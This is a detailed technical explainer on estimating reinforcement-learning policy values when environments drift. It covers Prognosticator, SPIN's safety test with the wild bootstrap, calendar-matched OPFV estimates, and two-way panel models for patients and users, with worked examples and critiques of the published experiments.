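Chandak and colleagues developed the least-squares forecast as part of Prognosticator, a method for finding new policies. The method adjusts a policy's parameters to increase the average forecast over the next few episodes, and it rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its choices. Logs from a nearly deterministic policy would not show changes in situations the policy no longer visits, and they would produce extreme importance weights when the analyst later used them to evaluate other policies. The researchers found the method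 sensitive to the size of the reward for randomness.

Like importance sampling, the method needs no model of the environment. The forecast uses only one number per episode, however complicated the website or patient. But these numbers are noisy, because each comes from a single weighted episode.

A second version of Prognosticator reduces this noise. It fits the curve to the unweighted returns and uses the importance weights to set how much each episode counts in the fit. When the logs contain an episode that the evaluation policy would almost never produce, ordinary importance sampling gives it an estimate near zero, which pulls the curve down. The second version gives that episode almost no influence on the fit. If the curve is a constant, this version becomes the familiar estimator that divides by the sum of the weights.

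The paper's theorems cover only the stationary case, where the environment never changes. In that case, the ordinary forecast is unbiased if the episodes are independent and the basis includes a constant. The second version can be biased in small samples, but both approach the true value as the logs grow. Fitting a trend when there is no drift therefore makes the estimate noisier but not systematically wrong. With a straight-line trend and long logs, a forecast one period ahead needs about four times as much data as a plain average to reach the same standard error.

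In 2020, the researchers tested Prognosticator on three simulations: a recommender for a user whose interests changed in seasonal cycles, a task with a moving target, and insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. They compared it with a method that learned only from the newest data and one that gave all past data equal weight. Without drift, all the methods did about equally well on the recommender. As the drift sped up, the performance of both comparison methods fell quickly on the recommender and the moving-target task, while the two versions of Prognosticator held up better.

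Insulin doses can take any value in a continuous range, which makes importance weights especially variable. In the insulin simulation, the ordinary version did no better than weighting all data equally, and only the second version followed the trend well. These results use the best of 2,000 settings for each method, and an analyst with only logs could not tell which setting was best. The experiments also capped the importance weights at values between 5 and 15, which reduces noise but introduces bias.

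*Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Problems* (Chandak, 2022) compared different bases on the recommender. Polynomials worked well, and so did Fourier functions, which are waves of different frequencies. A straight line did poorly, as expected when interests rise and fall in cycles.

### SPIN

Prognosticator gives a forecast without an interval. In a second 2020 paper, Chandak and colleagues added an interval and used it to decide whether to replace an existing policy. Their method, SPIN (safe policy improvement for non-stationary settings), aims to keep the probability of choosing a policy worse than a known safe one at or below α.

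As their Lipschitz theorem permits large swings in value even when the environment changes slowly, they make an assumption about the value series itself. For every policy, they assume that the value in the environment of episode i is

$$\phi(i)\,c+\xi_i,$$

where c is a fixed list of coefficients and ξ_i is noise with a mean of zero. This is the *smooth-performance assumption*. The coefficients can differ between policies, and the noise can have a different distribution in every episode, but it must be independent from one episode to the next. The same curve must also continue through the episode being forecast. The drift also has to be passive.

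SPIN then works as follows:

1. It divides the logged episodes into a training set and a test set.
2. It searches the training set for the policy with the highest lower bound on its forecast value. This policy is the candidate.
3. On the test set, it computes a lower bound for the candidate and an upper bound for the safe policy, each with an error probability of α/2.
4. It deploys the candidate if the candidate's lower bound is higher than the safe policy's upper bound. Otherwise it runs the safe policy.
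5. It collects new episodes with the chosen policy and repeats the process.

The safe policy also needs a forecast, because drift can change its value. If both bounds are correct, the candidate is at least as good as the safe policy, and the probability that either bound fails is at most α. The printed algorithm is stricter than this description because it passes an error rate of α/2 to a routine that halves it again. With α = 0.05, each bound has a nominal error probability of 1.25%.

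Splitting the data prevents the search from choosing a policy whose bound is high only by luck. Suppose an analyst compares 100 policies on the same data, and each has an independent 2.5% chance of a lower bound above its true value. The chance that at least one bound is too high is 92%, and the search is more likely to pick those policies. SPIN checks only one candidate on the test set.

Comparing two separate bounds is safe but requires a large lead. If both forecasts have a standard error of s and each bound has an error probability of 2.5%, the candidate's forecast must be ahead by about 3.9s. A single 5% test of the difference would require only about 2.3s if the two errors were independent and normally distributed. An analyst choosing between two policies could instead subtract one value series from the other and forecast the difference.

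### The wild bootstrap

SPIN's bounds require an estimate of how far a forecast might be from the true value. An ordinary t interval assumes that the noise is normally distributed and equally large in every period. Value series often violate both assumptions. Logging policies change over time, which changes the spread of the weights, and a few large weights can make the estimates highly skewed.

In the advertising example, weighted clicks become less noisy as B's click rate falls. An ordinary calculation uses the same average noise for every block and gives a standard error of 0.020 for the eleventh block. The correct figure is 0.016, because the newest blocks have the most weight in the forecast and the least noise. If B's click rate had risen by the same amount instead, the newest blocks would be the noisiest. The correct standard error would be 0.024, and the ordinary 95% interval would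 cover the true value only about 91% of the time.

SPIN instead uses the *wild bootstrap*, a method from econometrics that simulates many alternative value series from a single one:

1. Fit the curve to the value series, and record the fitted value and the residual for each episode. The residual is the difference between the estimate and the fitted value.
2. Toss a fair coin for each episode, and reverse the sign of its residual if the coin comes up heads.
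3. Add these residuals to the fitted values to create an artificial series.
4. Fit the curve to the artificial series and make a new forecast.
5. Subtract the original forecast from the new one, and divide by the new forecast's estimated standard error. The result is an artificial t-statistic, t*.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 many times, and sort the values of t*.

For example, if the fitted value in the tenth advertising block is 0.08 and the estimate is 0.10, the artificial series has either 0.10 or 0.06 in that block. Each residual stays in its own episode, so periods with noisy estimates are also noisy in the artificial series.

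If a_i is the weight of episode i in the forecast and e_i is its residual, the estimated standard error is

$$\hat s=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i^2e_i^2}.$$

The interval for the future value is then

$$\left[\hat J_{n+k}-\hat s\,t^*_{1-\alpha/2},\;\; \hat J_{n+k}-\hat s\,t^*_{\alpha/2}\right],$$

where the subscripts give the percentiles of the sorted t* values. SPIN uses 500 artificial series for the safety test. In the search it uses 200 and a quicker calculation, since a poor bound there can lead to a poor candidate but does not affect the test.

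Other forms of the bootstrap do not suit this problem. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs (Supplementary Material)* explains that resampling (time, estimate) pairs treats time as random. Shuffling the residuals between episodes assumes that all episodes are equally noisy, and resampling blocks of neighbouring episodes assumes that the process is stationary.

The wild bootstrap generates symmetric noise even when the real noise is skewed, because it makes each residual positive or negative with equal probability. It also cannot simulate events that never appeared in the logs. If the logs happen to contain none of the rare episodes with enormous weights, the value series is too low, and this error cannot be detected from the residuals.

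### What the coverage theorem guarantees

Chandak and colleagues prove that the interval's coverage approaches 1−α as the number of episodes grows. Besides smooth performance, the proof requires independent episodes, a Fourier basis, and a logging policy that gives every action at least some fixed positive probability in every state. The theorem does not give the number of episodes needed to bring coverage within, say, one percentage point of 95%.

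The interval is for the expected value φ(n+k)c, which is an average over the environments that might occur in that episode. The policy's value in the environment that does occur differs from this average by the noise ξ. Suppose that half the variance in the value series in the ten-period example comes from ξ and the rest from sampling. If the noise is normal, a 95% interval for the expected value one period ahead has only about an 83% chance of containing the policy's value in the environment that occurs. An interval for the total reward the policy will collect would need to be wider still.

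Suppose a hospital wants to know how a dosing rule will perform next Tuesday. The theorem covers the rule's average performance over all the ways that Tuesday could go, so the actual result could be much worse if there is a flu outbreak.

The limit in the theorem also depends on how the analyst measures time. The papers write the Fourier functions as sin(2πmx) and cos(2πmx), for m = 1, 2 and so on. If x is a whole episode number, every sine is 0 and every cosine is 1. The functions then cannot describe any trend, so the analyst has to rescale time first. In the Prognosticator experiments, Chandak divided each episode number by the number of the last episode to be forecast, and used only cosines.

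With this rescaling, the waves stretch as the logs grow, so adding episodes shows the same curve in finer detail, with less change between neighbouring episodes. If the waves have a fixed length instead, adding episodes only adds repetitions of the same cycle. Neither case describes a website whose users keep changing at the same rate in new directions.

The rescaling can also force the forecast to equal the fitted value at time zero. This happens if the printed formula is taken literally, because its waves complete whole cycles between the start of the logs and the forecast episode and so return to their starting values. In the advertising example, the forecast for the eleventh block is 0.26, the same as the plain average. Cosines that can also complete half cycles, cos(πmx), avoid this. Two of them give a forecast of 0.089, compared with 0.04 from a straight line. An analyst should test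 a chosen basis on a simple made-up trend like this one before relying on its forecasts.

The theorem also does not strictly apply when SPIN is used repeatedly. After the first update, the logging policy depends on earlier results, so the episodes are no longer independent. Chandak and colleagues point out the same problem for Prognosticator. They expect their results to hold without independence but have not proved it.

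### The recommender and diabetes simulations

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on versions of the recommender and diabetes simulations, aiming for at most 5% unsafe choices. They compared it with a method that also tests each candidate but treats the environment as stationary, basing its intervals on the average value over past episodes. The initial safe policy was close to the best one for the starting conditions, much as a doctor's first prescription is chosen for the patient's condition at that visit.

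The researchers ran each method with 1,000 combinations of settings at each speed of drift and reported the average result instead of the best. The size parameter of SPIN's Fourier basis was between 2 and 5, so in some runs the basis could not match the true trend exactly.

The table gives the results for the recommender, where each product's reward rose and fell in a seasonal cycle. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of choices that were worse than the safe policy, and the second is the improvement over the safe policy on the paper's normalized scale. Speed 0 means no drift.

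| Method | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0%; 0.62 | 4.7%; 0.28 | 6.4%; 0.21 | 6.6%; 0.18 |
| Safety test assuming stationarity | 0.0%; 0.85 | 19.8%; 0.12 | 15.3%; 0.07 | 11.9%; 0.07 |
| Forecasting without a safety test | 9.4%; 0.73 | 37.6%; 0.22 | 40.2%; 0.16 | 38.6%; 0.19 |

SPIN's failure rate was below the target at speed 1 and slightly above it at speeds 2 and 3. With drift, it also improved more than twice as much as the stationary method. Without drift, the stationary method was just as safe and improved more, because it did not use data to estimate a trend.

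The last row shows the effect of removing the test. That method forecast future values but deployed its candidate every time, and whenever there was drift, more than a third of its choices were worse than the safe policy. A forecast without an interval is therefore a poor basis for deployment, even when the method can follow the trend fairly well.

Changing how SPIN divided the data made little difference to safety. With 75% of the episodes used for the search and 25% for the test, the failure rates at speeds 1 to 3 were 3.6%, 5.1% and 5.4%. The improvement was smaller because candidates were less likely to pass a test with so little data. With the proportions reversed, the failure rates were 4.6%, 6.5% and 7.0%.

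The diabetes simulation was a harder test of the assumption. Each episode simulated one day of a patient's life in 1,440 one-minute steps. The patient's body moved back and forth between two sets of characteristics, such as different sensitivities to insulin. The policy had two adjustable numbers that set the insulin dose for a given blood glucose level and meal size. Because the body's response is nonlinear, a policy's value may not follow a simple curve even when the patient's characteristics do.

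SPIN and the stationary method improved treatment by similar amounts, but only SPIN kept its failure rate near 5%. The stationary method sometimes found better policies than SPIN, but its bad choices cancelled out the gain. The evidence on safety is less direct than for the recommender because the researchers did not know the policies' true values and had to compare average returns. They also ran each combination of settings only once.

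### Why slow drift was the most dangerous

The stationary method failed most often at speed 1, the slowest drift in the experiment. Its failure rate was 19.8% there and 11.9% at the faster speed 3.

Chandak and colleagues attribute this to the width of the method's intervals. Fast drift makes rewards fluctuate more, so the estimates vary more and the intervals are wide. Few candidates can then pass the test, and the method usually keeps the safe policy. Its failure rate at speed 3 was low because it rarely changed the policy, not because its forecasts were better. Under slow drift the estimates vary less and the intervals are narrow, so the method often deploys a candidate that did well in the past but is no longer better.

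Seasonal cycles may have added to the effect. If drift is fast, the logs cover several full cycles, so products that take turns being popular have similar averages. If drift is slow, the logs may cover only the part of a cycle in which one product was ahead, so that product looks clearly better just before its popularity falls.

The failure rate was zero without drift, so it must rise before it falls as drift speeds up. The experiment tested only three speeds above zero, too few to show where the rate peaks. The peak speed will depend on how much data the analyst has, since more data narrow the intervals and make slower drift dangerous. Whether drift is slow enough to ignore therefore depends on how the likely change in value compares with the width of the interval.

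### Jumps, correlated noise and repeated tests

The smooth-performance assumption rules out sudden jumps. If one occurs, fitting a smooth curve can make it look like a continuing trend, even after the jump is over. Suppose a policy's value is 0 for five periods and 1 for the next five, and will stay at 1. A straight line fitted to the ten periods predicts 1.33 for the eleventh and 2.70 for the twentieth. If the jump instead happens just before the tenth period, the line predicts only 0.40 for the eleventh. In both cases, an analyst who knew when the jump happened would predict more accurately by averaging only the periods after it.

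Noise that carries over from one period to the next is harder to detect. For example, a big news story might change what visitors click on for several days. If the correlation between neighbouring periods is 0.5 and halves with each further period, the standard error of the ten-period line, one period ahead, is 0.98σ, compared with 0.68σ for independent noise. A 95% interval that ignores the correlation then has about 83% coverage, even if the analyst knows σ exactly. The wild bootstrap does not correct this, because it randomizes each episode separately and so destroys the correlation.

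Chandak and colleagues suggest using autoregressive models, such as the ARIMA model that Thomas and co-authors used on marketing data, with a version of the wild bootstrap designed for such models. These models can follow local changes instead of fitting one curve to the entire record, but the analyst must still assume that the relationship between neighbouring points will stay the same.

The researchers also recommend testing whether the chosen basis fits the logs. This can reveal a clearly wrong shape, but a test on past data is unlikely to detect the small bends that matter most for distant forecasts. If the analyst tries many bases and keeps the one that fits best, the usual interval leaves out the uncertainty from that choice. When the business has a known calendar, with weekly patterns or holiday sales, that calendar can be a better guide than a general curve.

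Ideally, every safety test would use new data. SPIN instead adds new episodes to its old test set and reuses the whole set, which gives narrower intervals but makes the tests depend on one another. The researchers found the resulting error small compared with the error from wrongly assuming stationarity. Their failure rates of 6–7% at the higher speeds include this error and errors from small samples and imperfect bases, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

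Even with new data every time, the 5% limit applies to each update separately. A company that updates its policy every week makes 52 updates a year. If each had an independent 5% chance of being worse than the safe policy, the chance of at least one bad update would be 93%. To keep the yearly chance within 5%, the company could limit each test's error probability to about 0.1%, but it would then need much more data to approve any change.

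### Forecasting the cause of the drift

Another approach is to forecast the part of the environment that changes, and then estimate how the change affects a policy's value. *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) assumes that a set of parameters fully describes the drift, and that a noisy measurement of these parameters is available after every episode. The method forecasts the next parameters from recent measurements, builds a model of the future environment and searches for a good policy in that model.

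For a robot, the measurement might be motor friction. It could be far less noisy than an importance-weighted return, and one forecast would work for every policy. But the analyst needs an accurate model of how friction affects the robot. If something else is changing too, such as the weight of the robot's load, even a perfect forecast of friction can lead to a wrong estimate of a policy's value.

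More recent work in offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies from logs alone, also forecasts the changing quantity. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) considers sensors whose readings are off by a fixed amount within each episode, but by a different amount in the next. For example, a robot in a maze might misread its position by two metres throughout one episode and by three throughout the next. The maze, the robot's movements and the rewards stay the same.

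FORL forecasts these sensor errors with Lag-Llama, a general time-series model that needs no further training on the series. Lag-Llama uses the errors from earlier episodes to generate many possible values for each future episode. In FORL's setup, the earlier errors become known only after a certain number of episodes have passed.

FORL then improves on the forecast during the episode. If the robot moves north three times and then hits a wall, it must have started three steps south of a wall. A second model, trained on the original logs, uses such sequences of movements to generate possible positions for the robot. FORL combines these with the forecast to estimate the robot's true position. On standard benchmarks with sensor errors taken from real-world time series, FORL consistently did better than the methods it was compared with.

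FORL does not require choosing a trend shape, such as a line or a set of waves, and it allows for abrupt changes between episodes. But it forecasts a sensor's future error rather than a policy's future value, and it gives no confidence interval for that value. Its corrections during the episode also depend on observations that are available only once the policy is running.

An analyst could give a series of value estimates to a model like Lag-Llama and use the spread of its predictions as an interval. However, the estimates are noisy, while FORL receives exact past values, so the predictions would mix estimation noise with real changes in value. The interval's coverage would also depend on whether the series behaves like those in the model's training data, and the theorem for SPIN would not apply.

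## Using calendar patterns and similarities between users

Many changes repeat. A shop that sells more every Sunday will probably sell more next Sunday, so an analyst can forecast that day from past Sundays without fitting a curve to the whole record. Other changes, such as a new hospital guideline, do not repeat but affect many people at once. If the logs follow many people over the same period, an analyst can separate such a shared change from lasting differences between people.

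### Matching dates

Shimizu and colleagues built the Off-Policy Estimator for the Future Value (OPFV) around repeating patterns. It covers problems with a single decision per visit. Each log entry has a date t_i, a situation x_i, an action a_i and a reward R_i, and the target date t′ lies after the end of the logs. The analyst chooses a *calendar feature* φ, which sorts dates into groups, for example by day of the week. The expected reward of action a then splits into two parts:

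$$r(x,t,a)=g(x,\phi(t),a)+h(x,t,a).$$

The calendar effect g is the same on all dates in a group, and the residual h is whatever remains. The split itself requires no assumptions, because h can take any form.

Suppose that in the advertising example A's click rate is always 0.1, while B's is 0.6 on Sundays and 0.25 on other days. B's average rate is still 0.3, so the usual estimate of the new policy's value remains 0.26. But the policy is worth 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.50 on a Sunday and 0.22 on any other day.

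To estimate next Sunday's value, OPFV multiplies each importance weight by a second factor. This factor is 1/p(φ(t′)) if the visit falls in the same group as the target date, in this case Sundays, and zero otherwise. Here p(φ(t′)) is the share of logged visits in that group. The factor averages 1 over the whole log, so the estimate is the average weighted reward on past Sundays, about 0.50.

This average describes past Sundays, and the next one may differ. OPFV therefore adds a reward model r̂(x,t,a), fitted to the logs with the date as one of its inputs. If w_i is the usual importance weight, the full estimate is

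$$\hat J_{t'}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{\mathbf 1\{\phi(t_i)=\phi(t')\}}{p(\phi(t'))}\,w_i\bigl(R_i-\hat r(x_i,t_i,a_i)\bigr)+\sum_a\pi(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,t',a)\right].$$

This is the doubly robust formula with two changes. The corrections come only from matching dates, and the last sum uses predictions for the target date instead of the logged dates. If the model always predicts zero, only the matched average remains.

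The support condition still applies, and the logs must also contain matching dates. For example, a shop with records only from January to June has no December data to match.

### When the bias vanishes

If the mix of situations stays the same over time, the bias of OPFV is

$$E\left[\frac{\mathbf 1\{\phi(t)=\phi(t')\}}{p(\phi(t'))}\Bigl(\bigl[r(x,t,a)-r(x,t',a)\bigr]-\bigl[\hat r(x,t,a)-\hat r(x,t',a)\bigr]\Bigr)\right],$$

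where the situations and dates come from the logs and the actions from the evaluation policy. The first square bracket is the true difference in reward between a matching past date and the target date. The second is the difference according to the model. The calendar effect cancels because both dates are in the same group, so the bias is the model's average error about how the residual changes.

The bias is zero if the model correctly predicts every change in the residual between matching dates, including when there is no change. The model's predictions can all be wrong by the same constant, because constants cancel.

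Suppose B's Sunday click rate falls by 0.02 a week over ten logged weeks, from 0.69 to 0.51. Its average is 0.60, so the matched average is still 0.50. On the next Sunday, the rate will be 0.49 and the policy will be worth 0.41, so the estimate without a reward model is about 0.09 too high. A reward model with the correct slope removes this error, even if all its predicted click rates are 0.2 too high.

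Continuing the slope past the end of the logs is the hard part. For their experiments, Shimizu and colleagues used a random forest, a model that predicts by averaging logged outcomes and so cannot extend a trend. At best, it would repeat the last logged Sunday's rate of 0.51, leaving a bias of 0.016 for the next Sunday and 0.16 for the Sunday ten weeks ahead. The researchers acknowledge that accurately estimating the residual on a future date requires data from that date or strong assumptions, and that no estimator can converge to the true future value in their general setting.

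The mix of visitors may also follow the calendar, for example when more families visit at weekends. An extended version of OPFV uses a second calendar feature for this mix and averages the model's predictions only over visits from matching dates. Its bias formula has the same form, but holds only if dates in the same group have the same mix of visitors.

### The cost of matching

If all seven days of the week are equally frequent in the logs, the matching factor is 7 for Sundays and 0 for other days, so the estimate uses only a seventh of the logs. A Sunday click on B has a combined weight of 4 × 7 = 28. If visits are equally noisy on all days, the standard error grows by a factor of √7, or about 2.6.

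The table shows how different features would perform for next Sunday with 10,000 visits and no reward model, assuming click rates depend only on whether the day is a Sunday and visits are spread evenly over the groups.

| Calendar feature | Groups | Matching visits | Bias | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10,000 | −0.24 | 0.009 |
| Day of the week | 7 | 1,429 | 0 | 0.034 |
| Month and day of the week | 84 | 119 | 0 | 0.12 |
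| Hour and day of the week | 168 | 60 | 0 | 0.17 |

Matching by weekday removes a large bias but moderately increases the estimate's noise. Also matching by month or hour only adds noise here, because click rates do not depend on either.

The width of the interval also depends on how the analyst computes it. Hoeffding's inequality gives a half-width of 0.38 when applied to all 10,000 visits, with weighted rewards between 0 and 28. It gives 0.14 when applied directly to the 1,429 Sunday visits, with weighted rewards between 0 and 4.

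Finer features reduce bias only if the past dates that still match resemble the target date more closely, and sometimes they resemble it less. Shimizu and colleagues argue that the bias falls because fewer dates match, but fewer matches cannot reduce it on their own, since the factor 1/p(φ(t′)) makes up for them. Suppose that a policy's value falls by 0.01 a month, the logs run from January to December, and the target is the following January. Matching by month uses data that are a year old, so the estimate is 0.12 too high. The average over the whole year is 0.065 too high, and December's average is only 0.01 too high. Matching by month is worthwhile only if January differs enough from other months to outweigh a year of drift.

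### Choosing the calendar feature

OPFV can choose among candidate features using only the logs. Ideally it would choose the one with the smallest mean squared error, but that depends on the unknown future value. Shimizu and colleagues instead treat the estimate from the finest candidate as unbiased, and choose the feature that minimizes

$$\bigl[\hat J_{t'}(\phi)-\hat J_{t'}(\phi_{\text{finest}})\bigr]^2+\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\phi).$$

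In the example, suppose the candidates are no matching and matching by weekday. No matching gives a squared difference of about 0.058 and almost no variance. Matching by weekday gives a difference of zero and a variance of about 0.001, so it is clearly the better choice.

The choice of feature is less reliable when the finest feature leaves few matching visits. If all dates are alike, a coarse feature has no bias, but its estimate still differs from the finest one's by chance, and the criterion counts this difference as bias. In this case, if visits are equally noisy and the estimates are normally distributed with known variances, the coarse feature scores better than the finest one only about 68% of the time.

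More data can fix that problem, but they cannot show that a past pattern will continue. A change after the logs end affects every candidate's error in the same way, so it cancels when the errors are compared. Choosing a feature therefore requires a forecast. For example, the data can show that Sundays were different, but the analyst has to predict that they will stay different in the same way.

The evidence for that forecast is stronger the more often the pattern has recurred. A month of logs contains four or five of each weekday, but a year of logs contains only one December, so an analyst cannot distinguish a December effect from a one-off event that month.

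### Experiments with OPFV

In their 2025 simulation, Shimizu and colleagues spread 1,000 logged decisions over one year and estimated a policy's value at different times in the next. Each decision had ten possible actions. The expected reward depended on a seasonal effect and a residual, weighted equally, and the year had eight seasons of about 45 days each. They compared OPFV with importance sampling, a doubly robust estimate and Prognosticator, which fits a trend to the value series.

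OPFV's estimates followed the changes in value through all eight seasons, while Prognosticator's were far off in the first two. OPFV had higher variance than importance sampling and the doubly robust estimate but much lower bias, and it was the most accurate overall for logs of 500 to 4,000 decisions. Selecting the number of seasons from the data worked almost as well as knowing it. When the seasonal effect's weight was 20% or less, all the methods did about equally well. The researchers plot the errors instead of listing them.

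The simulation suited OPFV in two ways. First, the residual depended on time only through the day of the week, so everything that affected rewards in the second year had already occurred in the first, and there was no trend to extrapolate. Second, Prognosticator was at a disadvantage because, according to the printed formula, its longest wave spanned the whole period from the start of the logs to the target, which was nine to sixteen seasons, while a yearly cycle needs a wave of eight seasons. When the researchers gave Prognosticator the seasons instead of waves, the gap between its mean squared error and OPFV's shrank by about half.

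Their test on real data used KuaiRec, recommendation logs from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. They trained policies on logs from 5 July to 4 August 2020 and evaluated them on the following month. The reward was the share of a video's length that a user watched, which can exceed 1 if the user replays it. In both months, a policy that recommended videos at random did relatively well on Sundays and badly on Mondays, so the weekly pattern continued.

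Policies trained with OPFV had an average estimated value of 1.67 when OPFV used a selected calendar feature and 1.60 when it used the day of the week. The best alternative, which chose videos using a reward model, reached 1.48, and Prognosticator reached 1.39. OPFV's lead over the reward model is uncertain because results varied widely over the ten runs, with standard deviations of 0.63 for the best OPFV version and 0.31 for the reward model. If the runs were independent, the gap of 0.19 has a standard error of about 0.22.

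This experiment tested whether OPFV helps find good policies, not how accurately it forecasts a given policy's value. The researchers did not know the learned policies' true values, so they approximated them by averaging three standard off-policy estimates from the second month.

Shimizu and colleagues give no confidence interval for OPFV. An analyst could calculate one from the spread of the matched visits, but it would be an interval for the average value over past Sundays, not for next Sunday's value. Suppose the value varies between Sundays with a standard deviation of 0.05, for one-off reasons such as the weather, and the logs contain ten Sundays. The forecast's standard error is then 0.063 instead of the 0.034 in the table. A 95% interval that ignores this variation would cover next Sunday's value only about 72% of the time. Even with unlimited visits on each Sunday, the standard error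 could not fall below 0.052.

### Changes that many people share

Bian, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Off-policy Evaluation in Doubly Inhomogeneous Environments*, developed a method for logs in which people differ from one another and conditions change over time. Each person contributes one long record, and drift here means change between the dates in that record. The method relies on a *two-way model*, a standard tool in economics. For person i on date t, the reward is

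$$R_{i,t}=\theta_i+\lambda_t+r(O_{i,t},A_{i,t})+\varepsilon_{i,t}.$$

The person effect θ_i is the same on all dates, as the effect of someone's education might be. The date effect λ_t is the same for everyone, as the effect of a holiday might be. The function r takes the person's current observation O and action A and is the same for all people and dates, and ε is noise.

A small example shows how the model separates these effects. Suppose a higher score means worse health. Patient 1 never receives a treatment and scores 5 in the first week and 8 in the second. Patient 2 scores 9 without the treatment in the first week and 10 with it in the second. The average score is 10 with treatment and 7.3 without, so the treatment looks harmful.

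But patient 1's score rose by 3 without treatment. If the week affected both patients equally, patient 2 would have scored 12 in the second week without treatment, so the treatment lowered the score by 2. Treating everyone that week would give an average score of (6 + 10)/2 = 8, compared with 10 for treating nobody. Working this out requires both patients' records.

Actions can also affect later observations, so Bian and colleagues give the transitions a similar structure. With fixed probabilities, the next observation comes from a distribution specific to the person, from one specific to the date, or from one that depends on the current observation and action. To estimate the value on a given date, the analyst works backwards:

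1. Fit the two-way reward model to all the records by least squares.
2. Use it to calculate the expected reward if the evaluation policy acts on the target date.
3. Fit another two-way model that predicts this quantity from the previous date's observation and action.
4. Repeat the process back to the first date, then average over the actions the evaluation policy would take there.

The two-way form holds at every step because rewards and transitions are additive. The result is the expected reward on the target date if the evaluation policy had been running since the first date. Errors do not build up over the steps, because the influence of an early observation fades. If the next observation depends on the current one only half the time, less than 0.1% of that influence remains after ten steps.

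The accuracy depends on which value the analyst wants to estimate. Bian and colleagues prove the following rates for N people and T dates, ignoring logarithmic factors and the error from approximating r. The last column leaves out constants.

| Target | Error shrinks like | 400 people, 25 dates |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all people and dates | 1/√(NT) | 0.01 |
| All people on one date | 1/√N | 0.05 |
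| One person over all dates | 1/√T | 0.20 |
| One person on one date | 1/√min(N,T) | 0.20 |

Longer records improve the estimate of a person effect, but they help little in estimating the effect of a particular date, because only that date's records contain it. For targets that concern one person, the theorem applies to the error averaged over possible starting observations.

The estimates are also approximately normal when both N and T are large, so an analyst can calculate ordinary confidence intervals. Besides additivity, the proof requires that different people's records be independent, that the function r be smooth, and that the regressions meet some technical conditions. The proof treats the person and date effects as fixed, so the intervals cover values under the conditions that occurred.

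### How well the two-way model worked

Bian and colleagues first tested the method on D4RL, benchmark data from simulated mazes and robots. They added sin(i) + cos(t) to the rewards of person i on date t, which creates exactly the kind of effects the model describes. With 20 records of 20 dates each, the method ranked first, sometimes in a tie, in 49 of 64 comparisons with eight other methods.

The two-way method's advantage was small. In the open maze, its mean squared error was 0.45, and the next best method's was 0.49. In one of the simulated cheetah tests, both were 0.56. For comparison, a method that ignored the added person effects would have a mean squared error of roughly 0.51 for individual people, since those effects have a variance of about 0.51.

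A second set of simulations, with 40 people and 40 dates, was designed to violate the additivity assumption. In some settings, person and date effects interacted, as when a holiday affects some people more than others. Each cell of the table gives the mean squared error of the two-way method, followed by that of fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method that learns one function for all people and dates.

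| Rewards; transitions | Overall average | One person | One date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive; alternating rules | 0.01; 0.01 | 0.48; 1.40 | 0.17; 0.85 |
| Additive; interacting | 0.66; 0.01 | 0.73; 1.26 | 0.10; 1.26 |
| Interacting; additive | 0.41; 0.04 | 0.51; 0.51 | 0.07; 0.37 |
| Interacting; interacting | 0.03; 0.02 | 0.17; 0.02 | 0.05; 0.08 |

The two-way method was better for particular dates in all four settings, but much worse for the overall average in two of them. The choice of method therefore depends on what is being estimated as well as on the model. Bian and colleagues also offer a version that allows interactions, and a diagnostic for choosing between the two.

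They then applied the additive version to hospital patients in Boston with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The records covered 20 treatment stages, and the outcome was a score for organ failure, where lower is better. The average estimated score was 7.26 for always giving a high dose of intravenous fluid, 6.85 for always giving a low dose, and 6.51 for giving a high dose only when the patient's score was at least 11. They report no confidence intervals for these averages.

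They chose the sepsis records partly because conditions may have changed over the ten years of data. But they appear to measure time by treatment stage rather than calendar date. If so, the date effect would describe how patients typically change between stages of treatment, not any improvement in hospital care from year to year.

### Grouping people with similar recent behaviour

People may not all change at the same time or in the same way. In *Doubly Inhomogeneous Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2022) divide people into groups and look for the latest change in each group. They assume that each person's environment was stable for some time before the logs end, and that people fall into a limited number of groups whose members currently behave the same way, though their earlier behaviour may differ.

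The method starts with a guess at how much recent data to use, for example the last tenth of the record. It groups people whose recent transitions fit the same model. For each group, it finds the longest recent window without a detected change, as Li and co-authors did. It uses these windows to regroup the people and repeats both steps several times. It chooses the number of groups and the best initial guess using a score that rewards a good fit and penalizes extra groups.

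Pooling makes small changes easier to detect. In theory, the records of a group of 50 people can reveal a change about a seventh the size of the smallest one detectable in a single person's record. If the number of groups is correct and the initial windows contain little outdated data, the share of people in the wrong group falls to zero as the records grow longer. With short records, some people may remain in the wrong group no matter how many people there are.

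Hu and colleagues simulated two groups of 25 people in which the coefficient linking one state to the next changed at different times. It changed from −0.5 to 0.5 at time 35 in one group and from 0.5 to −0.5 at time 15 in the other. The average coefficient across the two groups was zero both before time 15 and after time 35, so pooled data from those two periods would have hidden the change.

The researchers used the groups to learn policies, which they updated every 25 steps for 200 more steps. These policies earned almost as much reward as ones learned with the true groups and change points, and more than policies that ignored the groups, the changes or both. In another simulation, where both groups had the same best policy, pooling everyone's data worked best because dividing people into groups left less data for each policy.

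Another simulation, with three groups of 50 people followed for 26 weeks, imitated the study of medical interns in which Li and co-authors had tested each specialty separately. When messages had a strong effect, the method usually found the correct groups and changes. With weak effects, the error in the length of the stable window averaged about 20%, and the score for grouping accuracy was slightly above 0.5, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

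An analyst can apply ordinary off-policy evaluation to each group's stable window, although the usual confidence interval would not account for uncertainty about the groups and windows. Hu and colleagues intend a learned policy to be used only until the environment changes again, and the logs do not show when that will be.

### Predicting the date effect

The two-way model has the same limitation, because all four of its targets concern dates in the logs. The value on the next date depends on λ_{T+1}, which has not affected any record yet.

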